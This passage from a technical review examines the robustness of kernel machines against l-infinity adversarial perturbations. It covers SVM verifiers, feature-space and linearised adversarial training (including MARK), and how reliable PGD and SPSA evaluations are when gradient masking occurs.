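The last factor is positive and the same for every support vector, so it cannot affect the sign of f. Without it, the score becomes 1 − exp(2δ₁ − 2) if b is larger than a in the first coordinate. This is positive whenever δ₁ < 1. The guarantees for the same input are then:

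| Method | Guaranteed ℓ∞ radius at a |
|---|---|
| RKHS norm with the factor √d | 0.023 |
| Largest gradient in the box | 0.058 |
| Separate range for each kernel value | 0.069 |
| Separate ranges without the shared factor | 1 |

The example is extreme because a and b differ in only one coordinate. Real images differ in many pixels, so the remaining exponentials would also have wide ranges. The trick also requires a decision threshold of zero, but support vector machines usually include a constant term.

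### Verifying real support vector machines

SAVer verified ten-class classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Each classifier consists of 45 two-class machines that vote, so SAVer must also bound the number of votes for each class, which loses more precision. Ranzato and Zanella report that SAVer proved a significantly higher share of predictions robust than DeepPoly, a similar tool, did for neural networks. Since both the models and the tools differ, this does not show that the support vector machines were actually more robust.

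*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reported no verifier for support vector machines other than SAVer. Liu, Gu and Qin (2023) introduced another, SDVer, in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*. SDVer writes a Gaussian-kernel machine as a network with two hidden layers, one that squares the differences from every support vector and one that applies the exponential. It then allows mismatches between the values one layer outputs and the values the next receives, and adds each mismatch, times a multiplier, to the score's margin. For any choice of multipliers, the minimum of this sum is a lower bound on the true margin, and finding it splits into many small, easy problems. SDVer adjusts the multipliers to raise this bound, and a positive bound proves the prediction safe.

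Liu and colleagues compared SDVer and SAVer on four two-class tasks, using the first 100 test images of each. The two tools proved the same share of predictions safe with linear kernels, and SDVer did equally well or slightly better with polynomial kernels. With the Gaussian kernel, SDVer proved more predictions safe on all four tasks. However, SDVer is no faster than SAVer, its settings allow up to about ten million iterations, and it does not yet handle classifiers with more than two classes.

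## How can a kernel machine be trained against ℓ∞ perturbations?

Adversarial training has the same form for a kernel machine as for a network. It looks for the RKHS function f that minimises

Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓᵢ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖f‖²,

where ℓᵢ is the loss for the label of xᵢ and λ sets the strength of regularisation. With the usual losses, this objective is convex in f, because it is a maximum of convex functions. The difficulty is evaluating it: finding the worst δᵢ means maximising a curved function over a cube in d dimensions. The usual representer theorem also no longer applies, because the objective depends on f throughout each cube and not just at the training inputs.

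Researchers have made the problem tractable by changing the attack. In feature-space training, the attacker moves the feature vector Φ(xᵢ) directly, and the worst case has an exact formula. Yadav and colleagues still perturb the input, but replace f with its linear approximation near each training input.

### An attacker who moves the feature vector

Feature-space training grew out of a result about ordinary support vector machines. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that norm regularisation is already a kind of adversarial training. Their attacker may perturb every training input, but has one budget c for the sum of all the perturbation norms. If no linear classifier separates the training data, the highest total hinge loss this attacker can cause is

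original total hinge loss + c‖w‖\*,

where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights, which is ‖w‖₁ for an ℓ∞ budget. The attacker cannot do better, because the hinge loss rises no faster than the margin falls. The attacker can reach this value by spending the whole budget on one misclassified example, where the loss rises at the full rate.

Xu and colleagues consider a separate budget for each example too conservative, because it allows the worst disturbance on every example at once. Their objection is reasonable for noise in the training data, but an attacker at test time can perturb every example by the full ε. With 1,000 training examples, the shared budget must be 1,000ε to cover everything this attacker can do.

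A kernel machine is linear in Φ(x), so the same argument works in feature space with the RKHS norm. It remains to connect feature perturbations to input perturbations. Suppose K(x, z) = g(‖x − z‖) for a decreasing function g. By the feature-distance formula, an input perturbation of norm at most r moves the feature vector by at most

ρ = √(2g(0) − 2g(r)).

An attacker who may add any vector of length at most ρ to Φ(x) is therefore at least as strong as one who perturbs the input. *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"* (Forghani and Sadoghi, 2013) gives a counterexample to a theorem of Xu and colleagues relating robustness in the two spaces, but it does not affect the inequality here, which follows directly from the distance formula. The converse is false, since most vectors within ρ of Φ(x) are not the feature vector of any input. With the Gaussian kernel,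 for example, all feature vectors have length 1, but the attacker in feature space can choose a vector of any length between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ.

### Large training sets

Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, trained kernel support vector machines against this attacker on up to 200,000 images. The worst perturbation points directly along f or against it, depending on the label, so the highest hinge loss on an example is

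max(0, 1 − y(f(x) + b) + ρ‖f‖).

Wu and colleagues assume an ℓ2 budget. The resulting problem only gives an upper bound on the loss from input perturbations, although they call it equivalent to adversarial training.

For 200,000 images, the kernel matrix has 40 billion entries. Training avoids computing it by drawing a random batch of images and random cosine functions at each update. The product of a function's values at two images equals their kernel value on average. The program stores only the random seeds and regenerates the cosines when it needs them. The adversarial term adds little computation. Training on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and trucks took 18.3 minutes with the term and 18.0 minutes without it. An earlier adversarial method for linear support vector machines took 671 minutes.

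The published equations mistakenly subtract ρ‖f‖ from the loss instead of adding it, and the printed algorithm does the same. A larger norm therefore lowers the loss, so training regularises less than it would for an ordinary support vector machine. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, they did not test feature-space adversarial training.

The measured gains are modest. On cars and trucks, with a budget of 8/255, presumably in the ℓ∞ norm, the defense raised accuracy under the fast gradient sign method from 65.1% to 74.0%. Under ten-step PGD, accuracy rose only from 63.3% to 66.0%. Under an attack that uses no gradients, the ordinary machine was 52.8% accurate and the defended one 53.7%, when guessing would give 50%.

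### Squared loss and automatic regularisation

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, developed the method for regression. A feature perturbation of length at most ρ can shift the prediction by up to ρ‖f‖ in either direction, so the largest squared error is

(|y − f(x)| + ρ‖f‖)².

For an error of 0.5, a norm of 2 and ρ = 0.1, the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.49. This loss is convex in f and depends on f only through its values at the training points and its norm, so the usual representer theorem applies again.

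To minimise it, Ribeiro and colleagues use the identity

(a + b)² = min over 0 < η < 1 of a²/η + b²/(1 − η),

which holds for positive a and b, with the minimum at η = a/(a + b). Setting a = |y − f(x)| and b = ρ‖f‖ for each example turns the problem into a weighted kernel ridge regression. The algorithm alternates between solving this regression and updating the weights, and usually converges in a few rounds. Each round takes on the order of n³ operations, so large datasets would need further approximations.

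The weight updates also explain why the method needs little tuning. Substituting the best η gives a ridge penalty of λ‖f‖², where

λ = ρ² + ρ · (average absolute error)/‖f‖.

Noisier data leave larger errors, which automatically increase λ. With ρ = 0.1 and ‖f‖ = 2, λ is 0.035 when the average error is 0.5 and 0.06 when it is 1. Ribeiro and colleagues consider data with noise of size τ around a true function of norm R. They prove that if ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the mean squared difference between the fitted and true functions at the training inputs is of order τR/√n. Ridge regression also achieves this rate, but only if λ is chosen using τ/R, which is usually unknown.

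A shrinking ρ suits clean data. A defence against a fixed input budget needs a ρ that stays large enough to cover it, however much data is available. For the Gaussian kernel, ρ covers every input perturbation with

‖δ‖₂ ≤ σ√(2 log(2/(2 − ρ²))).

The published table of covering conditions has ρ in place of ρ² here, because of a mix-up in the proof between the feature distance and its square. For σ = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the correct radius is 0.20, but the published formula gives 0.64, which overstates the protection by more than a factor of three.

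None of the conditions in the table is for an ℓ∞ ball. The Laplacian kernel in the table, which is based on ℓ1 distance, covers an ℓ1 ball. This is a poor match for ℓ∞ attacks because an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a 28×28 image can have an ℓ1 norm of 24.6.

### The feature radius for an ℓ∞ budget

To cover an ℓ∞ budget with a Gaussian kernel, ρ must allow for the corners of the cube, at Euclidean distance ε√d. For d = 784 and σ = 2, this gives:

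| ℓ∞ budget ε | Distance to the corners | Feature radius ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 8/255 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| 16/255 | 1.76 | 0.80 |
| 24/255 | 2.64 | 1.08 |
| 0.3 | 8.40 | 1.414 |

At ε = 0.3, the radius is almost √2, the maximum distance between the feature vectors of any two inputs. The constraint therefore lets the attacker replace an image's feature vector with almost any other image's, including one from the opposite class.

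Training fails well before that point. With a Gaussian kernel, |f(x)| never exceeds ‖f‖, so if ρ is at least 1, the attacker's shift ρ‖f‖ can cancel any score. The function f = 0, which gives every input a score of 0, then minimises the worst-case loss. In this example, that happens at a budget of about 21/255.

Training can also return f = 0 at much smaller budgets. For the hinge loss without a constant term, f = 0 is optimal whenever ρ is at least the length of the average of yᵢΦ(xᵢ) over the training set. If the training images are so far apart that their kernel values are close to zero, this length is about 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 images. The radius needed for a budget of 8/255 is 43 times as large, so training would then return f = 0 even if some kernel machine withstood every ℓ∞ perturbation of that size.

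A larger σ helps training reach a nonzero solution. As σ grows, the condition for this with balanced classes becomes that the average images of the two classes are more than 2ε√d apart, a distance of 1.76 when ε = 8/255. But with a very large σ and strong regularisation, the machine behaves much like a linear classifier.

### A separate kernel for each coordinate

An extension by Ribeiro and colleagues offers a way around the factor √d. The model is a sum f₁ + … + f_D of functions from different kernels, and the attacker may move each kernel's feature vector by up to ρ at the same time. The largest squared error becomes

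(|y − f(x)| + ρ(‖f₁‖ + … + ‖f_D‖))².

This approach was proposed for data that combine several kinds of information, but it also suits ℓ∞ perturbations if each coordinate has its own one-dimensional kernel. An ℓ∞ perturbation moves each coordinate by at most ε, so with Gaussian kernels it moves each feature vector by at most ρ = ε/σ, regardless of the number of coordinates. For σ = 2 and ε = 8/255, ρ is 0.016. With linear kernels, the sum of the norms is ‖w‖₁, and the formula gives the exact worst case for a linear model.

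The sum of the norms can be up to √d times the single RKHS norm of f, so the smaller radius does not always give a smaller penalty. The model is also additive, so the effect of one pixel cannot depend on its neighbours. This is a severe restriction for images but may be acceptable for tables of measurements.

### Results on regression data

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their single-kernel method under ℓ∞ attacks on five regression datasets. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the mean, and negative for anything worse. For attacks of size 0.1, the scores were:

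| Dataset (input coordinates) | Ridge regression | Feature training, ρ ∝ 1/√n | Feature training, ρ = 0.1 | Input training, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone age (8) | −0.16 | 0.13 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| Diabetes progression (10) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Wine quality (11) | −0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 | −0.15 |
| Pollution and mortality (15) | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| US crime (127) | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

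Feature-space training did better than ridge regression on every dataset. With the shrinking radius, it did not lower R² on clean data, but with ρ = 0.1, clean R² fell from 0.57 to 0.38 on abalone and from 0.38 to 0.16 on wine. The pollution data cover only 60 locations, so the differences there are uncertain.

The comparison with input-space training is less convincing. That baseline trained directly on ℓ∞ perturbations, yet barely improved on ridge regression. The paper gives the baseline's training radius as 0.05 in the text and 0.1 in the tables. If training had used the test budget and found the true optimum, no other function in the RKHS could have had a lower worst-case error on the training data, apart from the effect of any extra regularisation. The poor result therefore suggests either an optimisation problem, as Ribeiro and colleagues suspect, or too small a training budget. These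 datasets also have far fewer coordinates than images, so the conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ loses much less.

### A linear approximation at each training input

Yadav and colleagues avoid the feature ball, which they call "often over-conservative", and return to perturbations of the input. For small ε, the linear approximation leads to the same ℓ1 loss-gradient penalty as for networks, and the objective becomes

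Σᵢ [ℓᵢ(f(xᵢ)) + ε|ℓᵢ′(f(xᵢ))| · ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁] + (λ/2)‖f‖².

This objective is not convex in f, because it multiplies the slope of the loss by the gradient of f. For two classes and the logistic loss, Yadav and colleagues use the fact that the slope is never steeper than 1 and minimise

Σᵢ [ℓᵢ(f(xᵢ)) + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁] + (λ/2)‖f‖².

Both f(xᵢ) and ∇f(xᵢ) are linear in f, so every term is now convex. But the penalty no longer shrinks on examples the machine classifies confidently. At a margin of 2, the true slope of the loss is 0.119, so the new penalty is 8.4 times the linear estimate of the attacker's gain.

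The objective in Yadav and colleagues' paper is an upper bound on the linearised loss, though they describe it as a bound on the robust loss. The true loss can be much higher because f curves between xᵢ and xᵢ + δᵢ. For example, the earlier machine f(x) = K(x, a) − K(x, b), with 784 coordinates and σ = 1, has a gradient at a with an ℓ1 norm of 0.27. The linear estimate is therefore that an attack with ε = 0.1 lowers the score by 0.027, but the worst attack lowers it by 0.848, from 0.865 to 0.017. A small penalty at the training inputs therefore does not certify robustness even at those inputs, let alone at test inputs.

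A certificate would need a limit on the curvature. For the Gaussian kernel, the second derivative of f along any unit direction is at most √3‖f‖/σ², so an ℓ∞ perturbation changes f(x) by at most

ε‖∇f(x)‖₁ + (√3/2)ε²d‖f‖/σ².

For d = 784, σ = 2 and ε = 8/255, the second term is 0.17‖f‖. If the gradient is small, the bound improves on the limit of 0.43‖f‖ from the feature distance alone. At ε = 0.3, the second term is 15‖f‖, which is too large to be useful.

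### Adding kernel derivatives to the machine

The objective now depends on the gradients of f at the training inputs as well as its values, so an ordinary kernel machine may not be the best solution. Yadav and colleagues use an extended representer theorem, which requires a twice differentiable kernel. The solution has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ [αᵢK(x, xᵢ) + βᵢ·∇ᵢK(x, xᵢ)],

where ∇ᵢK is the gradient of the kernel with respect to xᵢ and βᵢ is a vector with d coordinates. The reason is the same as in the ordinary theorem. The values and gradients at the training inputs are inner products of f with Φ(xᵢ) and its derivatives, so any part of f perpendicular to all of these vectors increases the norm without affecting the rest of the objective.

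For the Gaussian kernel, the extra term is K(x, xᵢ)βᵢ·(x − xᵢ)/σ². It is zero at xᵢ but has slope βᵢ/σ² there, so training can adjust the slope at an image without changing that image's own contribution to its score. For 12,000 images with 784 pixels each, an ordinary kernel machine has 12,000 coefficients and the extended one has 9.4 million. The method does not apply to the Laplacian kernel because that kernel is not differentiable at its peak.

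### The saddle-point problem and its updates

To deal with the corners of the ℓ1 norm, Yadav and colleagues write the penalty as a maximum again:

ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ = max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of ∇f(xᵢ)·δᵢ.

Training then minimises over f and maximises over all the δᵢ. This saddle-point problem is convex in f and linear in each δᵢ, unlike the original problem, in which the attacker faced a curved function. Each update draws b of the n training images and, with step size η, does the following for each:

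1. Compute f(xᵢ) and ∇f(xᵢ) with the current coefficients.
2. Subtract η(n/b)(s(f(xᵢ)) − yᵢ) from αᵢ, where s(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This is the usual step for logistic regression.
3. Subtract η(n/b)δᵢ from βᵢ, which reduces the slope of f in the direction δᵢ.
4. Add η(n/b)∇f(xᵢ) to δᵢ and clip each coordinate to the interval from −ε to ε.

Step 3 uses the value of δᵢ from before step 4. Step 4 can settle on a value between −ε and ε, whereas a sign step jumps from one to the other. The step size shrinks over time, and training can return a weighted average of the functions from all the updates. With ε = 0, the method reduces to ordinary kernel logistic regression.

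The printed formulas need two corrections. Step 2 is right for labels 0 and 1, but the paper defines the labels as −1 and 1. The updates leave out λf, the gradient of the regularisation term, although the derivation in the paper's appendix includes it. With this gradient, every update would also multiply all the coefficients αᵢ and βᵢ by 1 − ηλ.

The missing term matters for the theory, because Yadav and colleagues guarantee convergence only for λ > 0, but it probably matters little for the trained classifiers. Training ran for 500 updates, with a step size of 0.1·t^(−0.75) at update t. Even with λ = 0.01, the largest value they tried, the term would have shrunk the coefficients by less than 2% in total. The number of updates therefore probably limited the norm of f more than λ did.

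### MARK for more than two classes

With C classes, f has C outputs, and an attack can raise one while lowering another. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the outputs has an ℓ1 norm of at most 2. Yadav and colleagues therefore use the penalty

2ε · max over classes k of ‖∇f_k(xᵢ)‖₁.

This is still convex in f, but each βᵢ is now a d × C matrix. For 60,000 images, 784 pixels and ten classes, the machine has 471 million coefficients. They prove that the loss-gradient version of the problem has a solution in which each βᵢ is the outer product of one vector over pixels and one over classes, which reduces the number of coefficients to 48 million.

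Requiring this form makes the problem non-convex, because the average of two such products is usually not a product. For example, the matrices with rows (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0), (0, 1) both have the form, but their average does not. Yadav and colleagues also impose the form on the convex upper bound, but their proof is for the loss-gradient problem. The restriction could therefore exclude the best solution to the upper-bound problem, which is the one they solve.

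Their algorithm, MARK (Multiclass Adversarially Robust Kernel machines), works as follows:

1. For each image in a mini-batch, compute the class outputs and their gradients.
2. Update αᵢ with the usual cross-entropy step.
3. Find the class whose gradient has the largest ℓ1 norm, and subtract η(n/b) · 2ε times the sign of that gradient from this class's column of βᵢ.
4. Every one or two epochs, replace each βᵢ with a nearby product of two vectors and adjust the αᵢ so that f changes as little as possible.

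MARK uses the sign directly instead of updating δᵢ gradually, so the corners of the ℓ1 norm may again cause oscillation. The projection in step 4 is a non-convex problem, which the algorithm solves only approximately. The two-class method can approach the best solution to its convex approximation, but MARK has no such guarantee.

Yadav and colleagues trained ten-class kernel machines with a Gaussian kernel (σ = 2) on three datasets of 28×28 images. They allowed perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel for Fashion-MNIST, 16/255 for KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and 24/255 for QMNIST (a reconstruction of MNIST). At 24/255, feature-space training with this kernel would need a radius of 1.08 and would therefore return f = 0. The linearised penalty avoids this because it depends on the actual gradients at the training images.

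### Training time

On a single graphics processor, Yadav and colleagues measured these approximate training times for Fashion-MNIST:

| Model | Two classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel logistic regression | 5 s | 30 s |
| Kernel logistic regression, adversarial | 900 s | 86,000 s |
| LeNet (a small convolutional network), adversarial | 120 s | 720 s |
| Fully connected network, adversarial | 300 s | 900 s |

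Adversarial training of the kernel machine takes about 180 times as long as ordinary training for two classes and 2,900 times as long for ten. The ten-class machine takes about 24 hours to train this way, while the adversarially trained networks take 12 to 15 minutes.

The projection probably accounts for most of the ten-class training time. Each projection may take up to 100 refinement steps, and each step solves a linear system with the full kernel matrix, using up to 100 passes over the data. MARK itself makes only ten passes in total. The projection doesn't save memory during training, because the algorithm stores every βᵢ in full between projections, which takes about 1.9 gigabytes in single precision. Omitting the projection would keep the problem convex and might make training much faster, but the finished machine would have about ten times as many coefficients.

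## How well do kernel machines withstand ℓ∞ attacks?

Most of the evidence comes from Yadav and colleagues, who attacked kernel machines and neural networks on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST. For each type of model, they tried many settings and kept the one with the highest accuracy on clean validation images, rather than selecting for robustness. Their main attacks were PGD and its adaptive variant APGD-CE, which both perturb images to increase the cross-entropy loss. They also used SPSA, a gradient-free attack, as a check.

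### Kernel machines and ordinary networks

The table gives accuracy in percent under PGD for models without adversarial training. WideResNet is a much larger convolutional network than LeNet.

| Model | Fashion-MNIST, clean | 8/255 | 20/255 | KMNIST, clean | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| Laplacian support vector machine | 90.0 | 69.1 | 34.8 | 90.5 | 82.9 | 60.4 |
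| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 89.6 | 50.7 | 8.3 | 93.1 | 83.0 | 49.5 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.02 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |

On Fashion-MNIST, Laplacian ridge regression and LeNet are almost equally accurate on clean images, but at an attack budget of 8/255 the kernel machine is ahead by 39 points. WideResNet has the best clean accuracy but loses nearly all of it under attack. On KMNIST, both networks are still ahead of every kernel machine at 8/255, and the order changes only at larger budgets. On QMNIST, WideResNet is also ahead of Laplacian ridge regression at 12/255 (96.7% to 95.1%) but falls behind at 20/255 (75.9% to 89.6%).

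Yadav and colleagues conclude that kernel machines are more robust without adversarial training because their accuracy "degrades more gracefully" as the perturbation budget grows. "Degrades more gracefully" describes the results on all three datasets better than "more robust" does. At small budgets on KMNIST, WideResNet is the most accurate model under attack.

They also trained a two-class model for each of the 45 pairs of classes. At large budgets, the kernel machines beat the ordinary networks on most pairs. The largest gap was 70.3 points, between Gaussian logistic regression and a fully connected network on T-shirts and bags at 20/255.

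The ranking of kernel machines and ordinary networks is similar under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. On these datasets, the kernel machines mostly kept their advantage under ℓ∞ attacks, even though both kernels measure Euclidean distance. The comparison with adversarially trained networks depends more on the norm. Under ℓ2 attacks, Laplacian ridge regression is about as robust as networks trained at an ℓ2 budget of 1. Under ℓ∞ attacks, Gaussian logistic regression is the kernel machine that beats adversarially trained networks. The two rankings do not match up completely because the ℓ2 comparison covers ten models and the ℓ∞ comparison covers thirteen.

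### The result at 40/255

Gaussian kernel logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy on KMNIST at a perturbation budget of 40/255, without adversarial training. At the same budget, an adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0% and an adversarially trained fully connected network 20.1%. Those networks were trained at 16/255, so the test budget was two and a half times their training budget.

This result does not seem to come from the kernel or the loss alone. The Gaussian kernel with the square loss gives 12.5%, as does the Laplacian kernel with the logistic loss. It would be useful to know why this combination does so much better, and whether a different attack would lower the result. Yadav and colleagues report SPSA results for this model on Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST, where PGD was the stronger attack, but not on KMNIST.

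On KMNIST, the adversarially trained version, MARK, has 88.4% accuracy on clean images, 86.3% at a perturbation size of 8/255 and 82.4% at 20/255. Its accuracy drops 6 points from clean images to 20/255, while WideResNet's drops 68. But MARK's clean accuracy is about 10 points below WideResNet's, and on Fashion-MNIST it is the lowest of all the models compared.

Yadav and colleagues also estimated how far images are from a wrong prediction. For a few hundred test images per dataset, they used binary search to find the smallest ℓ∞ budget at which an attack succeeded. On the median KMNIST image, fooling ordinary kernel logistic regression took a perturbation nearly twice as large as fooling the adversarially trained networks. Fooling MARK took the largest perturbations. On Fashion-MNIST, at least, the sample contained only images that every model had classified correctly, which hides the kernel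 machines' lower clean accuracy. Like robust accuracies, these distances are upper estimates.

### Smoothness, length scale and loss

Less smooth kernels tended to be more robust. Yadav and colleagues varied the Matérn parameter ν from 1/2 (the Laplacian kernel) to infinity (the Gaussian kernel), keeping the length scale and ridge penalty fixed. As ν rose, robust accuracy fell on KMNIST, QMNIST and SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers), but showed no clear pattern on Fashion-MNIST. The RKHS guarantees would suggest the opposite trend, since the Laplacian kernel has only a weak guarantee for small changes.

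The behaviour of the kernels far from their peaks may help explain this. Moving an input by δ changes its distance to any training image by at most ‖δ‖₂, so it multiplies every Laplacian kernel value by a factor between exp(−‖δ‖₂/σ) and exp(‖δ‖₂/σ). For a 28×28 image, ε = 8/255 and σ = 2, these limits are 0.64 and 1.55. The ratio between the kernel values of two training images a and b can therefore change by a factor of at most 2.4. With the Gaussian kernel, this ratio changes by a factor of exp(δ·(a − b)/σ²), which can reach 5.8 if a and b are 8 apart, and more if they are further apart. An attacker can therefore shift more weight from one training image to another when the kernel is Gaussian.

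This gives a simple certificate for a two-class Laplacian machine. Let P be the sum of the positive terms in f(x) and N the absolute value of the sum of the negative terms. With the numbers above, no perturbation can change a positive prediction if P exceeds 2.4N. Many machines will not meet this condition, because large positive and negative terms often nearly cancel.

A shorter length scale generally made Laplacian ridge regression more robust at large perturbation budgets, although it could lower clean accuracy. With the Gaussian kernel, the effect varied more between datasets. As the length scale σ shrinks, the closest training images increasingly determine the score, so the machine behaves more like a nearest-neighbour classifier. This could make it more robust, but Yadav and colleagues tested length scales only with PGD, a gradient attack that can fail on a narrow kernel even when adversarial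 examples exist.

The effect of the loss is inconsistent. Among the Laplacian machines in the table, logistic regression is the most robust on Fashion-MNIST, but ridge regression is the most robust on KMNIST. Each model had its own length scale and regularisation, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the loss.

The ridge penalty is the setting most directly related to the RKHS norm. Small and moderate penalties made little difference. Large penalties improved robustness against large perturbations on Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST, but somewhat reduced clean accuracy. They gave no consistent benefit on SVHN. A smaller norm can therefore help, as the theory suggests, but it was not the main difference between robust and fragile machines in these experiments.

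### Learned features

An ordinary kernel treats all pixels alike. A Recursive Feature Machine instead learns which directions in the input matter:

1. Train a kernel machine with ordinary Euclidean distance.
2. At each training image, multiply the gradient of f by its own transpose, and average the results into a matrix M.
3. Train again with the distance √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)), which counts a direction more if f changed quickly along it.
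4. Repeat.

This usually improves clean accuracy because the machine can ignore uninformative variation. But it also stretches the directions in which the output was already most sensitive, so a perturbation along them moves the feature vector further. Yadav and colleagues found that robustness tended to fall with more rounds of feature learning. They give figures for a Gaussian machine on SVHN before and after:

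| ℓ∞ budget | Fixed Gaussian kernel | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| 1/255 | 58.2% | 71.1% |
| 2/255 | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| 4/255 | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| 8/255 | 34.4% | 21.3% |
| 20/255 | 21.3% | 9.8% |

Feature learning helps up to 2/255 and hurts from 4/255 onwards. The accuracy of 21.3% at 8/255 is hardly useful, because always guessing the digit 1 is right on about 20% of the standard SVHN test images. Yadav and colleagues nevertheless describe the Gaussian machine with learned features as the best of their models on SVHN, which partly reflects how weak the others are.

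The figures for the fixed kernel need another check. Its length scale of 0.05 is very short if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Two colour images that differ by 10 grey levels in every value are 2.17 apart, so their kernel value is about e⁻⁹⁴⁵, which a computer rounds to zero. Gradients can vanish for the same reason, and the SPSA tests did not include SVHN.

### Random features and gradient masking

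SPSA did expose one clear failure. A random feature classifier approximates a kernel machine with a weighted sum of random cosines, like those in the training method of Wu and colleagues. Yadav and colleagues approximated the Laplacian kernel with 50,000 random features and trained the classifier on KMNIST. Its accuracy under the two attacks was:

| ℓ∞ budget | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4% | 89.4% |
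| 1/255 | 87.2% | 77.1% |
| 4/255 | 85.8% | 56.3% |
| 8/255 | 84.6% | 30.1% |
| 20/255 | 81.1% | 8.6% |
| 55/255 | 59.4% | 8.0% |

At 20/255, this model does worse than guessing among ten classes, though it would be one of the most robust models in the study if judged by PGD.

The cause is the distribution of the cosines' frequencies. For the Laplacian kernel, this is a Cauchy distribution, which produces very high frequencies much more often than a Gaussian does. A cosine with 1,000 times the frequency adds no more to the score but up to 1,000 times as much to the gradient. The gradient therefore reflects tiny ripples in the score and is a poor guide to how the score changes over the distance the attacker can move. SPSA compares the loss at points a small but finite distance apart, so many of the fastest ripples average out.

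The exact Laplacian kernel has no such ripples because it averages over all frequencies. Laplacian kernel logistic regression kept 85.1% accuracy on KMNIST at 8/255 under PGD and more under SPSA. The random-feature approximation nearly matched its clean accuracy but lost most of its robustness. Random features for the Gaussian kernel showed no sign of gradient masking. At 8/255 on Fashion-MNIST, they kept 42.9% accuracy under PGD and 49.2% under SPSA, and their robustness increased steadily with the number of features.

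### What the attacks could have missed

SPSA was weaker than PGD on every model except the Laplacian random feature classifiers, and Yadav and colleagues take this as evidence against gradient masking. The evidence is fairly weak, because SPSA was often a poor attack that could detect only severe masking. On the Laplacian support vector machine for KMNIST at 40/255, SPSA left 69.2% accuracy, while PGD left 11.4%.

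SPSA was a weak attack because, for most models, it estimated each gradient from 16 random shifts of all 784 pixels. If the true gradient's coordinates have equal absolute size, such an estimate gets each coordinate's sign right only about 56% of the time. More shifts per step would give a stronger test.

The choice of loss may also have weakened PGD. Kernel ridge regression typically learns to output 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine. At those outputs, the cross-entropy loss assigns the correct class a probability of only 23%, and its gradient weights the correct class's score by 0.77 and each other score by 0.085. The attack therefore tries to raise all nine other scores about equally, when it would be more effective to concentrate on the highest one. Minimizing the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score would avoid this problem.

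APGD-CE is also only one part of AutoAttack, although Yadav and colleagues call it AutoAttack. The full ensemble would probably lower the accuracies further, as it did for neural networks, but the drop could be smaller or larger than it was for networks. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for networks might make kernel machines look more robust than they are, but consider this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth losses.

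### An earlier attack on narrow kernels

A smooth loss was not enough in an earlier case. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, attacked Gaussian support vector machines on MNIST by repeatedly lowering the score of the predicted class. The attack succeeded on 92% of the images when the kernel's length scale was about 3.2, but on only 24% when it was 1. The machine with the shorter length scale was also more accurate on clean images.

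They then changed the attack to lower the ratio f₁/f₂ instead of f₁, where f₁ is the highest class score and f₂ is the second highest. The new attack succeeded on 100% of the images against the same type of machine with the same length scale. The narrow kernel had made the gradients unhelpful to the original attack without making the classifier robust.

An example shows why the ratio works. Let f₁(x) = K(x, a) and f₂(x) = K(x, b), where a and b are 8 apart and σ = 1. Suppose the attacker starts at distance 1 from a, in a direction perpendicular to the line from a to b. The gradient of f₁ has length 0.61, and that of f₂ about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. Lowering f₁, or even f₁ − f₂, therefore moves the input directly away from a, and b has practically no effect on the direction. The input ends up where both scores are nearly zero and f₁ is still larger. But the logarithm of f₁/f₂ is a linear function of x,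 so lowering it moves the input in the direction from a to b at every point.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss combines the same class-score gradients, so PGD may fail similarly on narrow kernels. SPSA would not detect this failure, because it estimates the gradient of the same loss. Yadav and colleagues cite Han and Rubinstein for the finding that less smooth kernels are more robust, but do not mention that the ratio attack overcame the defence. Han and Rubinstein warn against concluding that a narrower kernel creates robustness.

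It is unknown whether the ratio attack would succeed within the ℓ∞ budgets above. Its perturbations had an average ℓ1 norm of 17.8, or less than 6 grey levels per pixel if spread evenly, but Han and Rubinstein do not report their ℓ∞ norms. When they limited the change to each pixel to 0.3 and also limited the ℓ1 norm, they tested only the original attack. The ratio attack does not apply to two-class machines, where the second score is the negative of the first, and it works less well when f₂ is negative. On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, it succeeded on 71% of the images, compared with 38% for the original attack. Despite its limits, it would be an obvious attack to try on the Gaussian machine that kept 73.4% at 40/255.

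### Other data and earlier findings

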